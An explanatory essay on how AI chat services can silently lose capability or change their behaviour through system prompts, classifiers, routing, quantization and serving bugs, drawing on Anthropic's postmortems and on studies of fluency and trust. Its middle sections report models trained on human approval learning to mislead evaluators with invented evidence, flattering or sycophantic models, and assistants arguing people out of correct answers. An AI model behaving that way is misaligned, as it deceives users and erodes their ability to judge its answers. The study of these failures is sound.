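# When users cannot tell that an AI system's answers have been degraded or filtered

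## What users can and cannot see of an AI service

When people use a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, their text goes to the computers of a provider (the company that runs the model and answers users' requests, whether or not it built the model), and an answer comes back. The model is a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text to produce more text, one fragment at a time. The provider can change almost anything about how the service produces answers from one day to the next, and the answers will usually still be well written. A silent change is one that makes the service worse at its tasks, or alters what it says and leaves out, without anyone telling the user when it affects an answer.

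*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that users pay for a model with advertised abilities, but a provider could save money by covertly substituting a cheaper one. Users can hardly tell, because they see only their own queries and the outputs. This opportunity to cheat does not prove that any provider has done so. The changes that Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged came instead from software bugs, safety measures, and attempts to make a service faster or its tone less gushing.

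### The path of a request

Suppose a programmer pastes an error message into a coding assistant and asks for a fix. The exact order of the steps that follow differs between services, but most of them occur in some form.

The provider places its own instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's text to set tone, length and rules. Users usually cannot see this prompt or how much of the earlier conversation the provider sends with it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes problems with both in the spring of 2026. On 16 April the company added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, that limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. It removed the line four days later because coding quality had suffered. From 26 March, a separate bug discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session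 had been idle for over an hour. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool, but could not see that the earlier reasoning was missing.

A safety classifier also examines the request. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* defines these classifiers as smaller automated AI systems that detect when someone asks for a restricted task or when the model produces a harmful output. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the checks also cover memory, files and web search results, so material the user never typed can trigger a classifier. The provider often responds with a fallback, which means it hands the flagged request to a different, usually weaker, model. Anthropic's apps then show the user a notice and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it.

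OpenAI described a somewhat different arrangement on a help page of June 2026. An account that sends too many risky-looking requests on cybersecurity or biology can face extra checks on everything it sends for a while, including requests on other subjects. The user sees a message about the delay and may choose a faster, less capable model. OpenAI promises not to "silently switch models through this control", but that promise covers only this control. Users of either service cannot see how sensitive a classifier is, and a provider can make it stricter without changing anything on the screen.

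Next, software called a router selects which of several models answers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the technical and safety document that accompanies the model, ChatGPT's router at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 based its choice on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needed and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Once a user reached the usage limit, smaller "mini" models took over. A month later OpenAI began testing a router that also switched models when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reposted by the developer Simon Willison (2025) that the switch applied message by message and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. The Decoder reported that the switch was obvious only to users who asked.

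In February 2026, OpenAI's monitors were rerouting suspicious cybersecurity traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cybersecurity tasks. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company had added a notice of this rerouting to the latest test version of one program and expected to add it to the others within days. The post *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), on a programmers' forum, describes how a user found the assistant slower and different in feel one afternoon, turned on the logs and saw GPT-5.2 named there. This is a single user's report, but it is consistent with OpenAI's account.

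Model labels do not always tell users which model is answering. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* explains that the menu shows "GPT-6" without naming the variant behind it, and that the service moves users on the $200 plan to an older model when their weekly allowance for the top one runs out. In March 2026 OpenAI introduced a fallback model, GPT-5.4 mini, that users could not select in the menu. Employers can also switch the model, using a workspace setting that sends automatically routed reasoning requests to a smaller one, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*.

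Routers can also fail by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a bug that, from 5 August 2025, sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. A label naming the model would probably not have exposed the error, since the requests were still for Sonnet 4.

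A provider can replace a model's weights, the numbers fixed during training, without changing the model's name. It can also store the weights at lower precision, which makes the model cheaper to run but may reduce quality. Cai and colleagues include this practice, called quantization, among the substitutions that an outside tester would have to detect. Arithmetic errors can also occur when a provider isn't trying to save money. In August 2025, Anthropic's attempt to fix a mismatch between two levels of numerical precision on some of its chips exposed a fault in the shortcut that finds the most probable next words. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

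Providers also set the reasoning effort, roughly how long the model works on a problem before it answers. Some services let users adjust this with a slider, but users who choose "medium" don't see how much computation the provider has assigned to that setting.

The output filter runs last and checks the answer itself. OpenAI's users may see the message "This content can't be shown", and Anthropic sometimes stops an answer midway. Users can see both of these interventions, but a filter that deleted one paragraph and let the rest through would leave no such sign.

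### Lost ability and shaped behaviour

These interventions can reduce a service's capability or shape its behaviour. Capability loss is a fall in how often the service gets tasks right, whatever the cause. A chatbot has lost capability if it used to convert recipes from four servings to six without error and now gets the flour wrong one time in ten. Behavioural shaping is a change in what the service says, omits or favours, made through training, instructions or filters. A supermarket chatbot instructed to favour the shop's own brands may convert the recipe correctly but never mention a cheaper flour from another brand.

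A single intervention can change an AI system's style and also make it less capable. The word limit in Claude Code was meant only to shorten answers, and weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, removing lines of the system prompt to measure the effect of each, and one test showed a 3% drop linked to the limit. Anthropic notes that the wordiness of Opus 4.7, the newest model affected, makes it better at hard problems, so an instruction to be brief may also make its work worse.

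A larger case followed on 29 October 2026, when OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT. OpenAI promised more concise answers and less flattery in its release notes, which are quoted in Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports from OpenAI's accompanying safety document that the updated model made more factual errors than the version of three weeks before on all six of the company's measures, though fewer than the August model. On HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, answers became about 12% shorter and the length-adjusted score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100; on the harder questions it fell from 27.2 to 22.8. The change in style and the loss of accuracy came in the same update, though the figures do not establish that brevity caused the errors.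 OpenAI announced the change in style in the release notes but left the loss of accuracy to a technical annex.

Neither term implies intent. The 2025 misrouting was accidental and silent, and Anthropic itself did not understand it for some weeks. In March 2026 the company deliberately reduced Claude Code's default reasoning effort and explained why in a message inside the product. Users still complained, most never changed the setting, and Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed in a 319-page system card that it deliberately weakened certain Claude Fable 5 answers, but had not told the users who received them. Willison noted that the company soon agreed to make the limit visible. Under the definition used here, the original limit was silent, because a disclosure elsewhere does not help a person judge the answer in front of them.

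Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company degraded its AI service on purpose. Anthropic said in 2025 that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Its detailed account of the bugs that degraded its answers makes this believable for those incidents, but the evidence comes from the company itself.

### What kind of good an answer is

How much this matters depends on whether the user can judge the answer. Economists classify goods by when, if ever, buyers can judge their quality. Buyers can judge a search good, such as clothes or stationery, before they buy it, and an experience good, such as a restaurant meal, only by using it. They cannot judge a credence good even afterwards, because they lack the expertise or because finding out would take more money or effort than it is worth. The economist Phillip Nelson distinguished the first two in 1970, and most economists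 now treat all three as points on a scale. A chatbot provides all three through the same interface. A rewording of the user's own email is close to a search good, since the user can read it before sending it. Code that runs or fails is an experience good, at least for its visible result, but running it may not reveal a security hole. A summary of a document is a credence good for anyone who does not then read the document. So is most medical advice, because a patient who recovers does not know whether the advice helped.

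### Five conditions that keep a change hidden

Five conditions make a change hard to notice, though this list is provisional. A change can go unnoticed without meeting all five.

1. The user cannot cheaply check the answer. This is the situation with credence goods, and it covers many of the tasks for which people most want help.
2. The surface of the answer is unchanged. One of Anthropic's bugs in 2025 put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions, which anyone could spot. Most errors come in the same fluent sentences as correct answers.
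3. The change touches few requests, or only a chosen group. Anthropic found that about 30% of the Claude Code users active during the misrouting had at least one message go astray, while others saw normal performance, and the complaints contradicted each other. A classifier narrows the group by design.
4. There is no stable record to compare with. Memory is a poor substitute. Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?* reports on a study of over 1.2 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two unnamed models. For the same pairs of unchanged models, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The data end in August 2024 and come from volunteers on one site. Still, they show that a sense of decline can grow where nothing has declined, which makes true complaints easier to dismiss.
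5. There is no notice and no outside test. A notice can make up for much of the rest, since a user who knows that a weaker model has answered can check the result or ask again. An outside test can do some of the same work when the provider is itself unaware of the fault.

### Trust collapse and its opposite

Trust collapse is the point at which users stop relying on a service's sound answers because they cannot tell them from bad ones. During the worst hour of the misrouting, 84% of requests to Sonnet 4 still went to the right servers. But a user who had heard about the bug and could not tell which answers it had affected would have had reason to doubt all of them, so even the good answers would have become much less useful. Economists have described similar failures in markets where buyers cannot judge quality.

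The opposite failure is that users keep trusting a bad system and don't complain. A Stanford study published in *Science* in March 2026 found that 11 models sided with people over personal dilemmas 49% more often than other humans did, according to Tom's Guide. The 2,400 participants preferred the flattering answers and came away more convinced that they were right. OpenAI had already withdrawn an overly flattering update to GPT-4o, then one of its models in ChatGPT, in April 2025. The company explained that it had given a lot of weight to users' immediate ratings, such as the thumbs-up button, Infobae reports.

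## Why fluent text hides mistakes and lost ability

People who cannot check an answer tend to judge it by how well it reads. This used to be reasonable, because writing a clear page on tax law took time and usually some knowledge of the subject, so a clear page was modest evidence that its author had that knowledge. A language model can write an equally clear page when the law in it is wrong. A service could therefore get worse at tax law without any change in how well its pages read, and readers who judge by the prose would not notice.

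The claims about readers' habits and the effort writing used to take are well supported, but the claim that an AI system's ability can fall while its prose stays fluent has been tested much less.

### Good prose as a sign of knowledge

Processing fluency is psychologists' term for how easily a person takes in information. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026), a paper on labels for machine-written text, cites work going back to 1999 showing that readers use this ease to judge whether something is true. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026), a paper on AI translation, draws on research showing that people also find easier text more credible and of higher quality, regardless of its content. A smooth translation can stray from the original, and the paper suggests that readers may rely on smoothness more when the original is difficult. They would then rely on it most where they are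 least able to check the translation.

In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), people edited abstracts of scientific papers, some written by humans and some by a model. They felt more confident about their edits when the original abstract was written by the model. Most of that difference disappeared once the analysis controlled for how readable they found each abstract.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examines what happened when language models made good writing easy to produce, using data from Freelancer.com, where programmers bid for small coding jobs with a price and a short written proposal. The researchers measured how closely each proposal fitted the job and used click data to measure how long the worker had spent on it. Before language models were widely used, tailoring a proposal one standard deviation more closely to the job raised a worker's chance of being hired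 as much as lowering the bid by $26, on a site where bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring because it reflected effort, which predicted whether the worker would finish the job. Once language models were in wide use, tailoring no longer predicted completion, and employers would pay far less for it.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, used data from the same site to study what happened when an AI tool for writing cover letters was introduced. The correlation between how closely a letter was tailored to the job and whether the employer replied fell by 52%. The drop was immediate, and it was larger among experienced employers, who presumably noticed the change sooner. Employers turned to workers' job histories instead.

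These employers relied on tailored writing, which stopped being a useful sign once anyone could produce it, and they coped because they could check work histories instead. A chatbot's user has no comparable history for the particular version of the service that gave an answer. The comparison is imperfect because tailoring differs from fluency, as does hiring a programmer from believing a chatbot.

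### The likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, shows how far a fluent answer should move a reader. The reader takes the odds that the answer is correct, as they stood before reading it, and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio:

P(fluent given correct) / P(fluent given wrong)

The table shows this calculation with illustrative numbers. Its last two rows give the share of all answers that read well when the writer is right 90% of the time and when the writer is right 75%.

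| | Human writer | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent when correct | 90% | 99% |
| Fluent when wrong | 30% | 97% |
| Likelihood ratio | 3 | 1.02 |
| Fluent answers at 90% accuracy | 84% | 98.8% |
| Fluent answers at 75% accuracy | 75% | 98.5% |

If a reader gives an answer a 50% chance of being right, fluent text from the human writer should raise that to 75%, but fluent text from the model should raise it only to about 50.5%. If the human writer's accuracy drops from 90% to 75%, a regular reader has a fair chance of noticing that the prose has got worse. The same drop in the model's accuracy produces only three more clumsy answers per thousand.

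Because the ratio is so close to one, reading an answer barely changes the reader's belief that it is correct. That belief depends almost entirely on how reliable the reader already thought the service was, and a silent change makes that estimate out of date while the text looks the same. Readers who treat the model's prose as they would a person's make a larger error. If the service is right 75% of the time, the correct odds are three to one, but these readers multiply them by three again and get nine to one, or 90%.

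Clumsy text is more informative than fluent text. In the table, 1% of the model's correct answers and 3% of its wrong ones read badly, so a garbled answer should cut the odds that it is correct to a third of what they were. In 2025, one of Anthropic's bugs put stray Thai and Chinese characters into English replies, which gave users a useful warning. Rowe grants in *Fluency is not evidence of quality* that a student who wrote clearly had usually thought clearly, but argues that readers should ignore fluency altogether when they judge a claim, which is sound advice for polished text but slightly too strong for garbled text.

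### What readers can tell from an explanation

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones. They recruited 301 native English speakers in the United States and gave each person 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation. The questions were either multiple-choice items from academic subjects, which GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM2 had answered, or trivia, which a version of GPT-4o had answered. Participants estimated how likely each answer was to be correct.

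The researchers compared these estimates with the probability that the model itself assigned to its answer, which chatbot users normally never see. Their main measure was how often a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while the 122 people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The internal probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but very little of it came through in the text.

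In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers varied the length of the explanation and the certainty of its wording. Long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) made people more confident than short ones (24 to 34 words) but did not make them better judges. People who read long explanations scored 0.54, and those who saw only a statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]" scored 0.57, a difference too small to be meaningful.

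The wording could help users judge answers, though. Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the stated certainty happened to match the model's internal probability, and found that people judged the reliability of those answers more accurately. This was a simulation using responses they had already collected, and in a real service the provider would have to make the wording reflect the probability. Matching the two also didn't make participants' own answers to the questions more accurate, since most of them knew too little to improve on the model.

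The researchers chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. People may therefore overrate the models less on everyday questions. The models are also old now.

### Training for approval

Training may be one reason an answer's tone is a poor guide to its accuracy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer adjusts the first model until its answers score well. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that raters often prefer an answer that sounds confident, whether or not it is correct. Training on such ratings can improve how answers sound more than it improves their content.

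Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models on two tasks. One was to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for the choice. The other was to write programs that solved set problems. They then hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to judge the story answers, with three minutes for each answer. Another 10 people, students with programming experience, judged the programs, with ten minutes for each program. The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after the training.

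After training, the evaluators approved 6 to 9 percentage points more answers on the stories and 14 points more on the programs, while the models' accuracy hardly rose. On the stories, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one form of training and from 47% to 70% with another. On the programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. Evaluators judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so reduced effort does not explain the change. The trained model's arguments contained fewer contradictions and used invented evidence that people found more believable.

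Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since seriously challenged this result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found that the training code cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) to fewer than 500. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough of the story to determine the answer. The model that scored the arguments received none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but had no way to check whether it was correct.

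Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the training runs with a newer model, full stories and some smaller corrections. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original run it had stayed near 50%, which is chance. They did not repeat the other training runs or the part with human evaluators. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that the limited information was intrinsic to a realistic design. The critics found no mention of this in the paper, and their account is more convincing. They still accept that optimising for approval can teach a model to mislead, and that this has happened in real products that learned from users' ratings.

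So the experiment is weak evidence about ordinary training, but it may be better evidence about hidden capability loss. If the critics are right, Wen and colleagues trained a model that seldom saw enough of the story to answer, and it learned to argue well enough to persuade people who had the passage in front of them. A model also lacks information it needs when a provider's bug drops part of a conversation, and it can still give a convincing answer.

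Also in 2024, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues published a study in *Nature* of several families of models as they grew larger and received more of this kind of training. The larger models were more accurate overall, but when they failed, they more often gave a wrong answer and less often avoided the question, according to OODA Loop's summary, *Bigger AI chatbots more inclined to spew nonsense*. Users can see from a refusal or an evasive reply that the model has no answer, but not from a plausible wrong answer. The researchers also found no range of easy tasks in which either the models made no mistakes or people reliably caught them. Providers have long since replaced the models studied, and the team's follow-up on models such as OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consisted of anecdotes.

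### Experiments with newer models

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a newer test of Steyvers's result. Psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and general facts, and did no better than chance. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an assistant, which in the first two experiments was GPT-4.5, released by OpenAI in 2025 and since withdrawn. The researchers had instructed the assistant to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it was always right for some students and always wrong for others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

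One group of students learned the correct answer after each conversation with the assistant. In the fifth conversation, they switched to the assistant's answer 95% of the time if its first four answers had been right and 61% of the time if they had been wrong. In a second group, which wasn't told the correct answers, the figures were 90% and 89%, so four wrong answers made almost no difference.

A third experiment, with 420 students, used a harder test in which the assistant had to talk people out of the correct answer they were surest of. With feedback, an assistant with a good record succeeded 67% of the time and one with a bad record 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Being able to argue made the assistant much more persuasive. Across all conditions, it succeeded 42% of the time when it could argue and 17% when it could only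 display its answer.

These experiments give a rough version of the likelihood ratio, based on whether the student was persuaded instead of whether the text was fluent. In the very first conversation, about a question the student felt sure about, true claims persuaded 84% of the time and false ones 57%, a ratio of about 1.5. In the last conversation of the first experiment, about the question the student was least sure about, true claims persuaded 76% of the time and false ones 82%, a ratio of 0.93, and the difference from 1 is well within chance. Being persuaded was some evidence of truth only for students who knew something about the question.

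The assistant in these experiments was told what to argue, unlike an ordinary faulty chatbot, and no student saw a good assistant turn bad partway through. The experiments therefore test silent change only indirectly. Students who learned from feedback that their assistant was usually wrong thought it almost equally likely that it was making mistakes or had been instructed to mislead them. Users who notice bad answers may be just as unable to tell capability loss from behavioural shaping.

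The confidence that newer models state is a weak guide to whether their answers are right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models stated an average confidence of 88% but were right 79% of the time. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their correct ones. They were also more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as the user's. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) is a case study of six leading models on a single unusual task. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Average confidence differed so much between models that a stated confidence level was a better sign of which model was answering than of whether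 the answer was right.

*Lost Before Translation* (2026) reports an experiment on the tone of ordinary prose, which is not quite the same as a percentage that a researcher asks for. Scientific texts passed from one AI system to another and lost their hedges along the way. Readers found the results more credible, trustworthy and convincing than the originals, even where the original had carefully expressed doubt. Their willingness to act on the texts did not rise as much.

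Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026 and compares those in which Claude produced a finished item, such as a document or an app, with the rest. In those conversations, people gave more detailed instructions but checked less. They were 5.2 percentage points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to ask the model to explain its reasoning. Perhaps a polished result looks as though it needs no checking. Anthropic suggests instead that accuracy may matter less in tasks such as designing a web page, or that people may test the result outside the chat. The data don't show which explanation is right, and the differences are small.

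### Where someone can check the work

The argument applies to readers who have only the text to go on. Users can check some answers directly, by running a program to see whether it stops with an error or by repeating a sum on a calculator. The strength of this evidence depends on how often wrong answers pass the check. If every correct program passes a test and one in ten wrong programs also passes, passing has a likelihood ratio of 10. A reader who thought the program had a 50% chance of being correct should then raise that to 91%, however well or badly the accompanying explanation is written. Programmers noticed the trouble with Claude Code in 2026 partly from its actions, such as odd choices of tool.

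But many checks are weaker than that. The student programmers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues had ten minutes and could run the code and write their own tests, but they still accepted 30% of the wrong programs before the model's feedback training and 48% after it. In a pilot study, evaluators had written only two or three simple tests per program. The researchers had trained the model to pass the two simplest tests for each problem, and its wrong programs often passed all the evaluators' tests. Those programs were also harder to read, which pushed evaluators towards relying on tests. Chandna and colleagues found shortened inputs and a tight limit on output length here too, which may have encouraged cramped code, so the size of the increase is doubtful. That dispute doesn't affect the 30% accepted before training, which shows that competent people can miss many wrong programs even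 when they can run the code.

Expert readers are another exception, at least in principle. A tax lawyer who knows the rule in question will notice when a chatbot gets it wrong, however elegant the wording. Experiments only partly support this. Steyvers and colleagues found that people who thought they knew a subject well judged the model's answers no better than others did. That finding says little about real experts, because the study recruited members of the public and relied on their own ratings of their knowledge. Jones and colleagues found that students who were more confident in their initial answer were harder to sway, although the assistant still talked many of them out of correct answers. They also point out that people mostly consult these systems about things they don't already know. A tax lawyer has less need to ask about rules she knows, and when she asks about foreign tax law,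 she is closer to an ordinary reader.

Users notice some faults. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, surveyed 220 people about misleading answers from ChatGPT. About 54% had come across oversimplified answers and 42% outdated ones, but these figures include only the faults that people recognised. The researchers distinguish obvious failures from implicit errors, which are harder to identify or check.

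### Whether lost ability leaves the prose alone

The argument also assumes that a model keeps writing well as it gets worse at its tasks. To test this directly, researchers could compress a model or replace it with a smaller one, then score accuracy and prose separately on the same questions. Most of the evidence above compares right and wrong answers from a model whose ability stayed the same, so it doesn't directly test this assumption.

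The nearest substitute is evidence from harder tasks. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* includes a set of tasks called LifeEval, on which the models' accuracy fell as difficulty rose, but their stated confidence fell too little to match. This shows that confidence doesn't always keep pace with falling accuracy, but not that a weakened model would keep its style, because the damage might also affect its writing.

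Prose should outlast a model's other abilities. A sentence can usually be written in many acceptable ways, so a slightly worse choice of word does no harm, while a sum has one right answer. Small losses also add up over a long task. If a model gets each of ten necessary steps right 99% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes the task about 90% of the time. At 97% per step, it completes the task only 74% of the time. Quantization or a switch to a smaller model should therefore harm long calculations, long programs and the recall of exact facts before it harms ordinary explanatory prose. This prediction has limits. Severe damage can affect the text itself, as Anthropic's stray characters showed. A smaller model may also have a recognisably different manner, and the early models that Zhou and colleagues studied often avoided the question, which made their limits visible.

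The October 2026 update to GPT-6 Luna is closer to a real case, because the model's answers became less accurate as they became shorter and less flattering. Many readers would welcome that change of style, so someone comparing the two versions on general impression could easily have preferred the less accurate one.

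## How a service becomes weaker without notice

Every answer from a large language model uses time on expensive chips, and most of the ways a service gets weaker start with an attempt to save some of that time. Others start with a mistake, or with an update that improves the service at one task but makes it worse at another. Users see much the same thing in each case, so their complaints alone seldom reveal the cause.

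### Lower precision and smaller models

Quantization saves memory by storing each of a model's weights in fewer bits. A model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, 100 gigabytes at 8 bits and 50 at 4. Smaller weights also make the model faster, because the chips have to read the weights again for every fragment of text they produce, and the provider can then serve more people with the same machines. But quantization also introduces rounding errors. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, and although engineers rescale the weights in small groups to limit the damage, most weights still end up slightly off. Usually this doesn't change the answer, because one candidate for the next word is far ahead of the rest. When two candidates are nearly level, however, rounding can put the wrong one in front. These errors matter most in a calculation or a line of code,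 where one mistake can spoil everything after it.

Routing saves money in a simpler way. Suppose a small model costs a tenth as much per answer as a large one, and the router sends it 70% of requests. The provider's computing bill falls to 37% of the cost of using the large model for everything. Users lose nothing as long as the small model gets only requests it can handle. But the router has to choose a model before either has tried to answer, and a short, casual question can be hard. If one request in ten is hard but looks easy, and the small model gets 50% of those right where the large one would get 80%, accuracy falls by 30 percentage points for the people who asked those questions, but by only 3 points across the whole service.

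Providers also switch users who reach a limit to smaller models. *ChatGPT Web* (2026), Tech Dev Notes' log of changes to the ChatGPT website, reports that on 6 July 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant Mini the model that takes over once a user has exhausted the allowance for GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI does not list the smaller model in the menu or offer it through its API (application programming interface, which lets other people's software send requests to a model). Users therefore cannot select it to learn how its answers differ, and testers have to use up an allowance before they can examine it.

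### Less reasoning and less context

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the provider has to compute all of it. A lower effort setting shortens this reasoning, so the answer arrives sooner, which some users will take for an improvement. Answer quality drops little on simple questions but more on tasks with many steps, because the model has less room to try a second approach or check the first.

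Providers can save computation by giving the model less of the conversation. A language model keeps nothing from one turn to the next, so the service sends it the whole conversation again each time the user writes. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, the fiftieth request contains 50,000. Providers avoid some of the repetition with a cache, which stores the work already done on earlier text, but they clear it after a period without activity. They can also leave out old messages, summarise them or remove the model's earlier reasoning. The model then responds to a shorter conversation than the one on the user's screen. If the service has dropped a message in which the user mentioned a nut allergy, the model may suggest a recipe that contains nuts.

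Serving faults are errors in the software that distributes requests among machines and turns the model's calculations into text. These faults save the provider nothing, but engineers often change this software to make it faster or cheaper, and they can introduce faults by accident when they do. Some of the faults in Anthropic's two postmortems began this way.

### Anthropic's three bugs of 2025

The misrouting of Sonnet 4 requests stayed small for more than three weeks. Then, on 29 August 2025, a routine change to how Anthropic spreads requests over its servers sent many more ordinary requests to the servers meant for very long inputs. The routing was also "sticky", so once a wrong server had answered a message, it was likely to answer the follow-up messages too. At the peak, when 16% of requests were misrouted, independent routing would have put one or two bad answers into a typical ten-message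 conversation. Sticky routing instead left most conversations unaffected and gave a minority a long run of bad answers, which helps explain why some users were furious while others saw nothing wrong.

Two companies paying for the same model in the same week could also have had quite different experiences of it, depending on which cloud service they used. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock but stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

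A wrong setting on some of Anthropic's servers caused a second fault, which began on 25 August. The fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belonged in the text, producing stray foreign characters and obvious syntax errors in code. It affected the models Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The third bug is the most instructive, because it could change an answer without making it look odd. Claude calculates a probability for every possible next token and then picks at random from the most probable ones. The calculation runs across several chips, and the ranking must be the same on all of them. In December 2024 Anthropic found that the most probable token sometimes vanished from the list, and its engineers added a workaround. The token vanished because the model computed its probabilities in 16-bit precision, but the software that prepares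 programs for the chips converted some steps to 32-bit, so two parts of the program could rank different tokens first.

In late August 2025 the engineers rewrote this code and removed the workaround, believing they had solved the underlying problem. The workaround had been hiding a second error. To save time, the program used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and this method returned completely wrong results for certain models and certain numbers of requests processed together. Whether the error appeared depended on what had run just before and on whether debugging tools were switched on. If a model is completing the sentence "The capital of Australia is" and the token for Canberra is dropped, the next candidate may well be Sydney, and the sentence will still be fluent.

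Anthropic confirmed this bug only in Haiku 3.5, its small model. It withdrew the change from Opus 3 after users reported problems that fit the pattern, and from Sonnet 4 as a precaution, though its engineers could not reproduce the bug there. It then switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

Anthropic's benchmarks, spot checks and trial releases to small groups did not catch the problem. The company gives several reasons. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final test score may hardly change. The evaluations were noisy. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Each bug also had different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports did not suggest a single cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody connected them with the load-balancing change made that day.

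A rough calculation shows how hard the early phase was to detect. Suppose a benchmark of 500 questions normally gives a score of 80%, and a misrouted request is half as likely to get a correct answer. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the true score falls by about 0.3 percentage points, while chance can move a score on 500 questions by 2 points. To detect the drop with reasonable confidence, Anthropic would have needed about 125,000 questions before the change and as many after it. At the peak, when 16% of requests were misrouted, the score would have fallen by more than 6 points, enough to notice if the test questions went through the same faulty routing as users' requests. Anthropic has since promised to run evaluations continuously on its public systems to catch faults like this one.

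Anthropic denies that it ever lowers quality because of server load. That denial is about the company's intentions, and a change in how it managed the load did make the answers worse.

### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Anthropic's second postmortem, dated 23 April 2026, traced complaints about Claude Code to three separate changes. Only the first two overlapped in time.

| Change | In force | Purpose | Measured effect |
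|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Slightly lower scores in internal tests; no figure published |
| Earlier reasoning removed after an idle hour, and by mistake on every turn after that | 26 March to 10 April | Faster and cheaper return to old sessions | No figure published |
| Word limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Shorter answers | 3% drop on one evaluation |

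In the first case, Anthropic deliberately lowered the model's default effort from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, and long reasoning also used up more of users' allowances. Anthropic knew from its own tests that medium effort gave slightly weaker results, but judged the shorter waits to be worth it. Before restoring the old default, the company tried a notice at startup and a more visible control for the setting.

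The second change was implemented incorrectly. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer to its reasons for earlier edits. The cache is gone after an idle hour, so Anthropic meant to remove the old reasoning once, at that point, to reduce the amount of text to process. A bug made the program keep removing it at every later turn, leaving only the latest block. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current task was lost. The repeated removals also stopped the cache from working, so the service had to process more text from scratch. Anthropic believes this is why some people, who were already getting worse answers, also reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

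This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and Anthropic's own daily use of the product. It appeared only in stale sessions, and two unrelated experiments hid it from the engineers looking for it. According to InfoQ (2026), staff were also using different builds of the program than customers were. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. When its engineers later had two of its models review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and the older Opus 4.6 did not.

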